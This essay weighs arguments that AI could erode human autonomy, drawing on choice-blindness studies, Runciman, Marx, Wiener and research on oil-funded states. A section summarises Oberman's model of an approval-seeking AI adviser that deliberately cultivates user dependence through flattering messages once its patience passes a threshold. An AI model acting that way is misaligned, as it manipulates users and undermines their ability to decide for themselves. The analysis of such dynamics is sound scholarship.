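Someone who follows good advice may still be making their own decision. A patient who accepts a surgeon's recommendation because it fits what she wants from life has made a sensible choice. Krook's evidence that AI is overtaking people consists largely of test results, such as GPT-4's 90% on the US medical licensing exam, where GPT-3 had scored 50%. The exam measures medical knowledge, but not how well an adviser knows what a particular patient would give up for another year of life.

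AI may come to predict that too, perhaps better than she can. Even then, some choices have value partly because of who makes them. A friend may like a birthday present less if he learns that an assistant chose it, and using software to predict everyone's vote would not be an adequate substitute for an election.

Making decisions also keeps a person practised at making them. Suppose an AI's decisions score 90 points each, a practised person's 80 and an unpractised person's 40. If someone stays in practice by making one decision in ten herself, she loses an average of 1 point per decision while the AI is available, but gains 40 points on each decision she must make without it. Practising therefore gives better results overall if the AI is unavailable for more than one decision in 41. So even someone who cares only about results, and knows that the AI chooses better, can have good reason to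 keep making some decisions herself.

A good adviser would tell her this, which reveals a tension in Krook's argument. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, an AI that acts in people's best interests would protect their autonomy, just as a good teacher refuses to do a pupil's homework. An AI that let people become helpless would not be serving them well by Krook's standard.

The argument can withstand this objection if something other than the AI's advice takes away people's choice. Institutions might do this, as the fourth assumption holds, or competition might, since it can keep people from acting on even an honest adviser's warning. But then the loss of autonomy would be due in large part to the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and less to the quality of the AI.

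### Whether anything can outweigh autonomy

Krook defends the first assumption with the example of the "happy slave". Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that slaves were happy and food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

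If Douglass was right, however, the example cannot show whether happiness could compensate for lost autonomy, because the slaves were not happy. Slavery also involved violence, the sale of children and forced labour for someone else's profit, so people are horrified by more than the loss of choice. A fairer example would be a contented person whom nobody exploits but who has no say in how she lives. Many people would still think that her life lacked something, but fewer would agree that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy.

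Krook also considers driverless cars. A study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found that they led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. If no benefit could outweigh any loss of autonomy, people should keep driving even though they cause about twelve times as many injury claims as the cars would. This conclusion is hard to accept, particularly because many of the injured are not drivers and had no choice in the matter.

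Krook replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. This is a good objection to that car, but not to driverless cars in general. A taxi passenger doesn't steer, but she still chooses the destination, which is usually the choice she cares about.

The assumption is more plausible if it is limited to a total loss of autonomy. Perhaps no reward could compensate for that, because someone who had lost all her autonomy could no longer judge whether she had received enough in return. But people hand over decisions a few at a time, and the narrower assumption does not establish which decisions they should refuse to hand over.

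### Choices that one can take back

Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant pay her bills and manage her savings, and she can stop whenever she likes. Laitinen and Sahlgren would count this as a failure to exercise autonomy over her money. But she may gain more control over things that matter more to her, as people can when they leave arithmetic to a calculator.

Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* sorts technologies by whether they augment judgement, configure people's options, simulate judgement or replace it. Autopilot replaces judgement because it corrects an aircraft's course by itself. Pilots lose autonomy while the system is flying but regain it by overseeing the system, since they still know how to fly and can take over. But replacement risks producing people who "retain the status of autonomous individuals but lack the habits that autonomy requires".

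Delegating a decision therefore need not reduce autonomy, understood as a capacity, if one can take the decision back. But this requires more than a legal right. The woman must be able to notice when the assistant's choices stop suiting her, manage the money herself or find someone else who can, and afford the switch. She could lose any of these abilities without any change to her rights or to her contract with the assistant's developer. No one makes her practise budgeting the way airlines make pilots practise flying. Whether delegation reduces her autonomy thus depends on whether she keeps these abilities over months and years of using the assistant.

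### An adviser whose influence grows

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models the relationship between a person and an AI that advises her well. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn it gives and could not find the way alone. She was free to ignore the assistant in each exchange, but her reliance on it built up over many of them.

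The model has one adviser and one person, who interact in rounds. It uses these quantities:

- **ε, influence:** the share of the time that the person does what the adviser suggests. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway.
- **η, cultivation:** how much a message increases her reliance, as a fraction of the behaviour that is still independent. Flattering messages have a high η.
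- **δ, decay:** the share of influence that fades in each round.
- **c, cost:** the approval that the adviser gives up when it sends a message that builds dependence instead of the most helpful answer.
- **α, approval gain:** the extra approval that comes with influence, because people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher.
- **γ, patience:** how much approval in the next round counts compared with approval now, from 0 to 1. An assistant with a long memory and long relationships has a high γ.

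Influence changes from one round to the next according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

The adviser does not aim to harm anyone. It maximises approval, and in each round it either answers or cultivates. Cultivating costs c at once and earns more approval in every later round. Oberman proves that the adviser never cultivates if its patience is at or below

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Above that threshold, and without decay, the best policy is to cultivate for a fixed number of rounds and then only answer.

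The simplest case has α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no decay, so γ* = 0.5. Starting from zero influence, one cultivating message raises ε by 0.1 and so earns 0.1 extra in each later round, worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) in total. If γ = 0.45, this total is 0.082, less than the cost of 0.1, so the adviser only answers. If γ = 0.55, it is 0.122, so the adviser cultivates and influence rises to 0.10. A second message can affect only the remaining 90% of behaviour, so it is worth 0.110, and influence rises to 0.19. A third would be worth 0.099, so the adviser stops. A small increase in patience, γ, therefore makes the adviser start cultivating influence, although its goal is the same. At γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives 21 cultivating messages in a row and an influence of 89%.

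Oberman measures what the person loses by how much she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. Suppose she values a hard task at 1 and an easy one at 0, and always does the hard one without the adviser. If the adviser has an influence of 0.19 and recommends the easy task, she follows it 19% of the time and gets 0.81 per round on average. If it recommends the hard task, she gets 1, but she can still guarantee herself only 0.81 because the adviser could switch to recommending the easy one.

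This is a better argument for Krook's conclusion than the example of the happy slave. It relies on the republican idea, which Oberman takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. The argument therefore works even if contented people really are happy and some benefits could make up for a loss of autonomy. A sceptic can reply that a loss which never happens matters less than one that does, which seems right. But the adviser's developer could sell it, retrain it or change what it rewards, so the guarantee has some value.

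The example does not explain why a kind adviser would gain influence. The message that recommends the person's own choice has an η of zero, so it does not increase her reliance. In the model, influence grows because an adviser that seeks approval builds it up.

In the model, even if a developer verifies before launch that users are not yet dependent, the adviser can make them dependent afterwards through messages that each look harmless. Wiping the adviser's memory regularly can remove its incentive to do this. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the adviser gains 0.097 from an early message that cultivates dependence in a session of 15 rounds, and 0.102 in a session of 16. Because it loses 0.1 by sending the message, it never cultivates dependence in the shorter session but does in the longer one.

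A cap on influence would limit how much control people could lose. A benefits agency could, for example, make officials decide a tenth of their files before they see any recommendation. But the software's developer might still profit from building up reliance below the cap. Neither a cap nor a memory wipe undoes the effects of past steering, such as a move to another city on the adviser's suggestion.

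Several of the model's assumptions make the person easier to capture than most people are. She either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it as information, whereas a real driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Her reliance depends on how much it has been cultivated and not on how good the advice is, so a series of wrong turns would not reduce it. She also has no second adviser to consult. In other ways the model is too optimistic, because it leaves out the possibility that her values change or her skills fade.

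Because the result is a theorem, it holds wherever its assumptions do. But Oberman chose the values of α, c and η for illustration, and they do not describe any real assistant. If α is zero, an adviser has nothing to gain from dependence. An experiment could test whether α is zero by checking whether people who rely heavily on an assistant rate identical answers higher than other people do.

### When fewer people learn

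To take a decision back from AI, people may also need someone who still knows how to make it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good AI advice could erode that knowledge. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case add a little to general knowledge as a by-product. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who finds a rare bug. Her main benefit comes from fixing her own system, and writing up the bug publicly would mostly help others.

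AI advice about her case replaces the part of learning that she is paid for, so she learns less, and the by-product shrinks too. She loses little by this herself, because her own contribution to general knowledge is tiny. If everyone does it, the loss can be large. General knowledge changes according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + Σ²,

where X is the stock of general knowledge, L is what people's learning adds and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. With Σ² = 0.01 and L = 50, the stock settles at 50. If learning halves, it settles at 39, and if learning falls by 90%, at 20.

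The decline may not stop there, because people have less reason to study their own cases when there is less general knowledge. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people's effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is 4.

This number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people make. When the stock of knowledge, X, is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for learning is proportional to the square root of X. If X falls to a tenth, maintaining it takes a hundredth of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make a tenth of their former effort, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only a thousandth, and knowledge disappears.

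If the elasticity of learning effort with respect to its reward is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it only while AI accuracy stays below a critical level. Beyond that level, general knowledge collapses to zero from any starting point. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but society does not get stuck with none, so erosion is a more robust result than collapse.

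In both cases, under a mild technical condition, people are best off with AI of limited accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy in which a regulator permanently caps the accuracy of AI advice. If knowledge has fallen too far, the regulator first suppresses the advice until knowledge recovers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider such a remedy politically infeasible. It would also mean deliberately giving patients worse medical advice. In the model, better sharing of what people learn raises welfare without making the advice less accurate. However, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens some learning.

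The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that advice about a particular case is worthless to people without general knowledge. That may be true of a doctor who has to interpret the advice, but a patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. She needs to understand even less if an AI agent acts for her. People could then become ignorant and remain healthy, as in Krook's scenario, rather than suffer the welfare disaster in the model.

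The other assumption, that AI adds no general knowledge, is already false in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In an extension of the model where AI adds some, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero. It rises with what AI discovers and falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. A more capable AI would presumably discover more and give more accurate advice, and the extension does not establish which effect would be larger. Even if AI discovered a great deal, people would still have to learn it before they could use it to check the AI.

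Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that don't overlap, and that overlap between generations would change its results on stability. Older people often teach younger ones for reasons other than their own gain. But teaching might only delay a collapse if each generation of teachers had learned less than the one before.

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and their result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. The most direct evidence Kallel and El Louadi discuss comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working out such problems, or they may now do so in private chats and company wikis, and data from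 one site cannot show which. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the mechanism would fail completely if people generally did that.

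## Whether people were already instruments of states, markets and companies

Krook assumes that people have autonomy now and could lose it to AI. Others doubt that people have much autonomy to lose. When the Pew Research Center asked experts whether people would control important decisions in 2035, Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, replied that people are not in charge of such decisions now and "rarely or never have been throughout human history". In Pew's report, *The Future of Human Agency*, Thomas Levenson, who teaches science writing at MIT, similarly says that AI partly serves to mask threats to autonomy that already exist.

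If people were already instruments of states, markets and companies, automated decisions expose an old condition more than they create a new one. Writers on politics and industry support this view by arguing that people gave up control to states, companies and factories long ago. Experiments also lend it support, because they suggest that people understand their own choices less well than they think.

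### States and companies as artificial agents

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) begins with the first page of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes the state as an "Artificiall Man" and compares it to a watch. People built this artificial man to protect them, so it had to be stronger than they were. It also had to work whoever was in charge. Hobbes preferred monarchy. He knew that a monarch could be a fool, but he thought a foolish ruler was better than an endless, violent dispute about who should rule.

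Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, calls states and companies artificial agents because they act in their own right and on a scale that no individual could match. He does not believe that a state is literally a robot or that it can think. States and companies resemble machines in that the same design works with different people in different places. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have both prospered although they have little else in common. States and companies have helped people become much richer and more than double their life expectancy, but they have also produced world wars and colonial exploitation. Runciman calls this change the First Singularity, after futurists' term for a moment when AI transforms human life.

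On this view, even powerful people depend on machinery they do not fully control. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suddenly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), an interview recorded soon afterwards, Runciman says it was a bit like ChatGPT firing Altman, because the company's odd structure allowed a handful of board members to do it. A president who presses the nuclear button can destroy a city only because a large bureaucracy is ready to carry out the order.

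Two reviewers object to Runciman's account from opposite sides. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, denies that "we" ever handed over control willingly, since colonised Indians and Native Americans did not. He also argues that liberal states served a particular class instead of standing above everyone. Donohoe, a serving Irish minister, points out in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover* that states and companies do not exist independently of their voters or shareholders. Eagleton's objection strengthens the claim that most people lacked control long before AI. But Eagleton sees other people in control where Runciman sees an impersonal machine, and people can in principle remove other people from power.

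Living under an artificial agent also does not make someone a mere instrument, as long as the agent responds to her interests and objections. Employers could use people as instruments without software, and Runciman gives a better example of this in the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. They had no union, earned little and worked in dangerous conditions, and nobody knows how many hundreds or thousands of them died. Runciman compares their treatment to the use of construction materials.

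### Workers as parts and aims that fit the means

Karl Marx compared workers to machine parts in the nineteenth century. He wrote in *Capital Volume One* that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, had described the factory both as a group of workers skilfully tending machines and as a vast automaton with workers among its organs. Marx replied in the same book that these were two different things. The first, in which the workers are in charge, could be true of any large-scale use of machinery, while the second was what happened when capitalists owned the machines.

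In *The Fragment on Machines*, notes written in 1858, Marx called factory workers the "conscious linkages" of an automaton. They watched the machine and prevented interruptions, and its movements determined theirs. In this account workers were mere instruments, and Marx also called them superfluous when capital had no need of what they did. According to *Capital*, the number of spindles in British cotton mills rose by about 1.6 million between 1861 and 1868, while the number of workers fell by about 50,000. Machinery was not the only cause of the job losses, because the American Civil War had cut off cotton supplies in those years and ruined many mills.

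Marx thought this effect of machinery was avoidable. He expected machinery to reduce the work people needed to do, which would benefit them once they no longer worked for capitalists. His account therefore supports the claim that workers became instruments long ago, but not that nothing can be done about it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, extended the comparison to offices in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that if an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. He counted government bureaus, armies, large laboratories and corporations as machines of this kind. He also discussed a governing machine that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined in 1948. It would collect data on markets and public opinion, predict how people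 would behave and advise the state. Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He worried instead that some people would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would govern by methods so indifferent to people that a machine might have devised them.

Wiener did think metal machines were different in one respect. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he observed that they can finish a task long before anyone understands how they did it, so criticism may come too late to be useful. A slow committee gives people time to object.

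Domination can also work by changing what people want. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) uses the term reverse adaptation for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His example is schools. Education is a vague aim, so schools adopt tests that a computer can mark, which cover only what a pupil can show by filling in squares on a sheet. Pupils and teachers learn what earns marks, and American high-school students spend much of their final year practising it while their writing gets worse. In Winner's account, people still take part at every step, but they come to aim at what the system can measure or supply.

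Winner experienced this on a small scale when a researcher surveyed his attitudes to the gas company. He had no opinion on whether its employees were prompt and courteous until he had to give one. He had strong opinions about private ownership of utilities, but the questionnaire had no place to record them. The cleaner who claimed a disability benefit had the same difficulty, because her form had no question about nursing her mother. Her reason became an unexplained gap before any software had read the form.

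Of these accounts, Winner's account of reverse adaptation helps the sceptics most, because it explains how people could lose control of their aims while still making choices. But new means often change what people want without harming them or making them instruments, as when someone takes up the piano because a friend is giving one away. Reverse adaptation is a loss when people still care about the original aim, such as learning to write, and the system leads them away from it. The loss is harder to identify once they have forgotten that aim.

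### How well people understand their own choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice being given something they had not chosen (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

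Participants pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). The figure rises to about a quarter if it includes people who said later that they had suspected something. Most of the others explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those for real choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*.

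Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it occurs with more than photographs. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which customers tasted two jams or teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters used double-ended jars, which they could turn over to offer the rejected product as the favourite. Other researchers have obtained similar results with voices, textures, smells, and moral and political opinions. The basic finding has replicated well, and researchers disagree mostly about how to interpret it.

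Some participants may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of covert detection from people's pupils and behaviour, and *Magic on the Menu* notes that the original trick works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen. This may be because people are reluctant to tell an experimenter that something has gone wrong. The choices also mattered very little, and people who miss a swapped photograph would probably notice if a much more important choice were switched.

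Even so, the finding gives people more reason to care who influences them, because it is evidence that they are easily influenced. In some studies, people who accepted a choice they hadn't made as their own later came to prefer it. An AI assistant that wrongly recorded what its user wanted could therefore change what she wanted, and she might sincerely give reasons for her new preference.

The evidence about judges shows a different weakness, which is that they often disagree about the same case. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 American federal judges how they would sentence the same 20 convicted defendants, based on their files. In an extortion case the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a fine of $65,000. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all.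 In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy and colleagues (1981) found similar disagreement among 208 federal judges given 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously favoured prison in only three cases.

These were exercises on paper, and a judge who met the defendant and heard the lawyers might have decided differently. But the disagreement is better established than a more famous finding about judges. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli parole boards approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break, which many readers attributed to hunger. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) replied that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to win parole anyway.

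The sentencing studies show that a defendant's future could depend heavily on which judge he got. They do not show that the judges lacked autonomy, since people who decide by their own values will often disagree. Software would treat identical files identically, which is an advantage, but it could also apply one person's mistake to every case. Suppose one benefits official in ten regards any gap in earnings as a sign of dishonesty. Then one claimant in ten with a gap gets an unfair hearing, and she may find a more sympathetic official when she appeals. If the agency's software adopts that official's rule, every claimant with a gap gets an unfair hearing.

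The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet seemed to find that the brain decides before the person does. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, participants reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. According to participants' reports, the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, some 350 milliseconds after the build-up began.

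However, the build-up need not be a decision. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) suggests that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a movement begins when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Libet's method averages many recordings, aligned by the moment of movement. Because each recording ends near the threshold, the average rises towards it even if the brain had not yet decided to move when the rise began.

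The kind of decision also matters. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between charities. They found a readiness potential when the choice made no difference to the donations, but none when it could determine which charity received $1,000. Libet's result is therefore evidence about the timing of arbitrary movements and has little bearing on a decision that takes weeks, such as whether to leave a job. Libet himself thought that people could still veto a movement after becoming aware of the urge. Autonomy requires that a person's values affect what she does, and they can do so before she is aware of deciding, through brain processes she never notices.

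### Three conclusions that sceptics draw

Sceptics may conclude from this that autonomy is an illusion, that it is partial and depends on institutions, or that losing it is nothing new. These conclusions are easy to confuse because the same examples seem to support all three, but they have very different implications for AI.

The experiments fall far short of showing that autonomy is an illusion. That would require evidence that people's values and reasoning make no difference to how they live. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment did choose a face, and the experimenters had to use trickery to give them the other one. If autonomy were an illusion, Krook's argument would fail at its first assumption, because people cannot lose autonomy they never had. But Britney Spears would then also have been as autonomous under her conservatorship as after it ended, which is hard to believe.

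The evidence fits the second conclusion much better. People can be poor at noticing what they have chosen, but someone with a written record of her choices can check it. Judges given the same file may disagree wildly, but an appeal court can correct an extreme sentence. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that people need others, and things like law and information, to be autonomous. Krook's first assumption therefore survives in a weaker form, because people have some autonomy, though in varying amounts, and could lose it. But the more autonomy depends on institutions, the more people stand to lose if automation makes those institutions worse.

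The claim that the loss is nothing new could mean that people have suffered the same kind of loss before, or that AI will not make it greater. Marx's factory workers and the builders in Qatar are good evidence for the first, but they cannot establish the second. An old kind of loss can still grow and cause new problems, as debt does for a household whose debts double in a year.

Lunenfeld's remark is ambiguous in another way. Most people have rarely controlled important decisions, but some people usually have. He adds that existing power structures are more likely to take control of AI than AI is to take control by itself, in which case a minority of people would rule the rest. Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually no people would be in control, and a long history of minority rule is not evidence against that.

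People have also changed the terms on which institutions use them. Marx himself records that British law cut the factory day from twelve hours to ten. The victory was limited, because employers then sped up the machines and got at least as much out of the shorter day. But the workers had some power, partly because the factories could not run without them.

### What happens when people can no longer refuse

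The main reply to the sceptics is that states and companies have always consisted of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document, strike or leave, and that automation removes those people. Runciman accepts much of this. He writes that states and companies have so far been unable to escape entirely from their human make-up, but that thinking machines may change that. Kulveit and colleagues call institutions' dependence on human cooperation "implicit alignment".

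After Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was chief executive again. Runciman had used the dismissal to show how a company can act like a machine, but the employees got the decision reversed. They could do so because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The power to refuse can protect bad decisions as well as prevent them, and the employees may have been wrong here, since the board's job was to keep the company to its mission even at the expense of profit.

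Human judgment can also prevent a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and told his superiors so. Runciman fears that states will want fewer such people. He tells Lewis that nuclear deterrence resembles a game of chicken, and that a state can look more determined if a robot presses the button, because a robot "won't have qualms". In that case a government would automate the decision because a person might refuse.

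Long before AI, employers used machines to make themselves less dependent on skilled workers. After the engineers' strikes of 1851, James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, introduced machine tools that a boy could supervise. He told an official commission that he had cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. Marx, who quotes this evidence, thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely as weapons against workers' revolts.

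Removing people who refuse is therefore not new either, but Nasmyth still employed 750 men who could strike, as well as the boys, and someone had to build and repair his machines. A workforce cut in half keeps some of its power, but would lose all of it if every worker were replaced. Marx also noticed a small group of engineers and mechanics who looked after all the machinery in a factory. Their modern equivalents could have more power than a thousand clerks, unless AI could do their work too.

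A more serious problem for the reply is that people often do not refuse. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a battalion of German reserve policemen whose commander offered to excuse men from shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in 1942. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. More dropped out during the killing, but the battalion still murdered some 1,500 people. Human staff are no guarantee against atrocity, and a system that reliably refused such orders would be better than most of those men.

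The battalion could carry on without the dozen men who refused, but one person can be enough to expose a secret. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal programme has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, exposure is almost certain. If automation reduces them to 20, the chance falls to 18%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not really independent, and large organisations do keep some secrets. But automation could make an institution much harder to expose even if it kept some human staff.

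An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders could refuse where a frightened official would obey, but if a state forced the system's developer to remove the refusals, every copy would start obeying at once. The 50 judges who could not agree on a sentence could not be relied on to treat defendants equally, but a government that wanted all of them to imprison an innocent person would have had to persuade or frighten each one.

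## What history shows about states that do not need their people

Every government so far has needed soldiers, judges and officials, but several have needed almost no taxpayers because oil revenue funds them. These governments are the closest historical test of the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people because they depend on them. If the claim is true, governments funded by oil should be less accountable to their people than other governments are.

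### How oil money could free a government from its people

Political scientists usually define a rentier state as one that lives mainly on money that foreigners pay directly to it and that only a few people work to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reports that oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and four other Arab states.

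The theory starts with taxes in early modern England and France, where people who had to pay for the government demanded a say in it. Suppose a government raises 90 of the 100 it spends by taxing its people. If half of them refuse to pay, it loses 45 and has to negotiate. If it raises 90 from oil and 10 from taxes, the same refusal costs it 5. Oil money can also buy loyalty through jobs and subsidies, keep merchants and civic groups dependent on the state, and pay for a larger police force.

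Ross draws on case studies that fit this explanation. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, pressure for representation grew when both fell in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

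### Whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. The regression predicted a state's score from its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. It controlled for the state's previous score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports lowered the predicted score by 0.035. Fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP, as in Kuwait or Nigeria, therefore lowered it by roughly 1.5 points.

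Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. The theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them instead of the state.

Ross found less support for the explanation than for the correlation between oil and autocracy. States that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and purchases were more democratic a year later, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%. The effect of taxes also disappeared within two or three years. Ross describes these tests as crude, and better data might have shown a larger role for the bargain over taxes. On these results, most of the correlation has some other cause, or one that these measures miss.

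Comparing countries with one another can also make older differences between them look like effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, had an absolute monarch before it had oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time. Using data on 163 countries going back to 1800, they gave each country its own baseline in the model, a method known as fixed effects. This removes the influence of permanent traits such as location. They found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his article that oil's effect was not statistically significant in a model with fixed effects.

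Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's own data. One of their objections concerns the 53 countries. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster, so oil may still have slowed the oil states' progress.

Their other objection is that for most of those two centuries governments did not have the oil money. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. One estimate puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. The difference between countries with and without oil appears only afterwards, as the annual chance of a transition to democracy shows:

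| Period | Oil income above $100 per person | All other countries | Oil income above $500 per person | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% | 0.74% | 3.51% |

At the later rates and with the $100 threshold, a country without oil would have a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with 29% for a country with oil.

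Andersen and Ross also found the effect in models with fixed effects, but its size depends on when they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. Part of the effect may also reflect the history of one region, since Ross's original estimate shrank by about 60% after controlling for whether a state was on the Arabian Peninsula.

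Most later work supports a narrow version of the theory. Lall filled gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data by statistical imputation and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied widely between regions. A review by Ross (2015), a party to the dispute, reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil generally harms democracy, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, are more sceptical, and think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

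The theory also implies that governments become more accountable as oil runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries whose production peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least a decade, and finds that the decline made their governments more democratic. This is useful evidence because governments find it hard to predict when production will peak, so they can hardly have timed their reforms to match.

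Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, and Andersen and Ross cite studies in which it had no average effect on democracies.

### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the best-known democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. It had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, more than sixty years before the first big discovery. According to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, it also had working courts, a capable civil service with little corruption, and a press that scrutinised both. The state has since invested its oil income through a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

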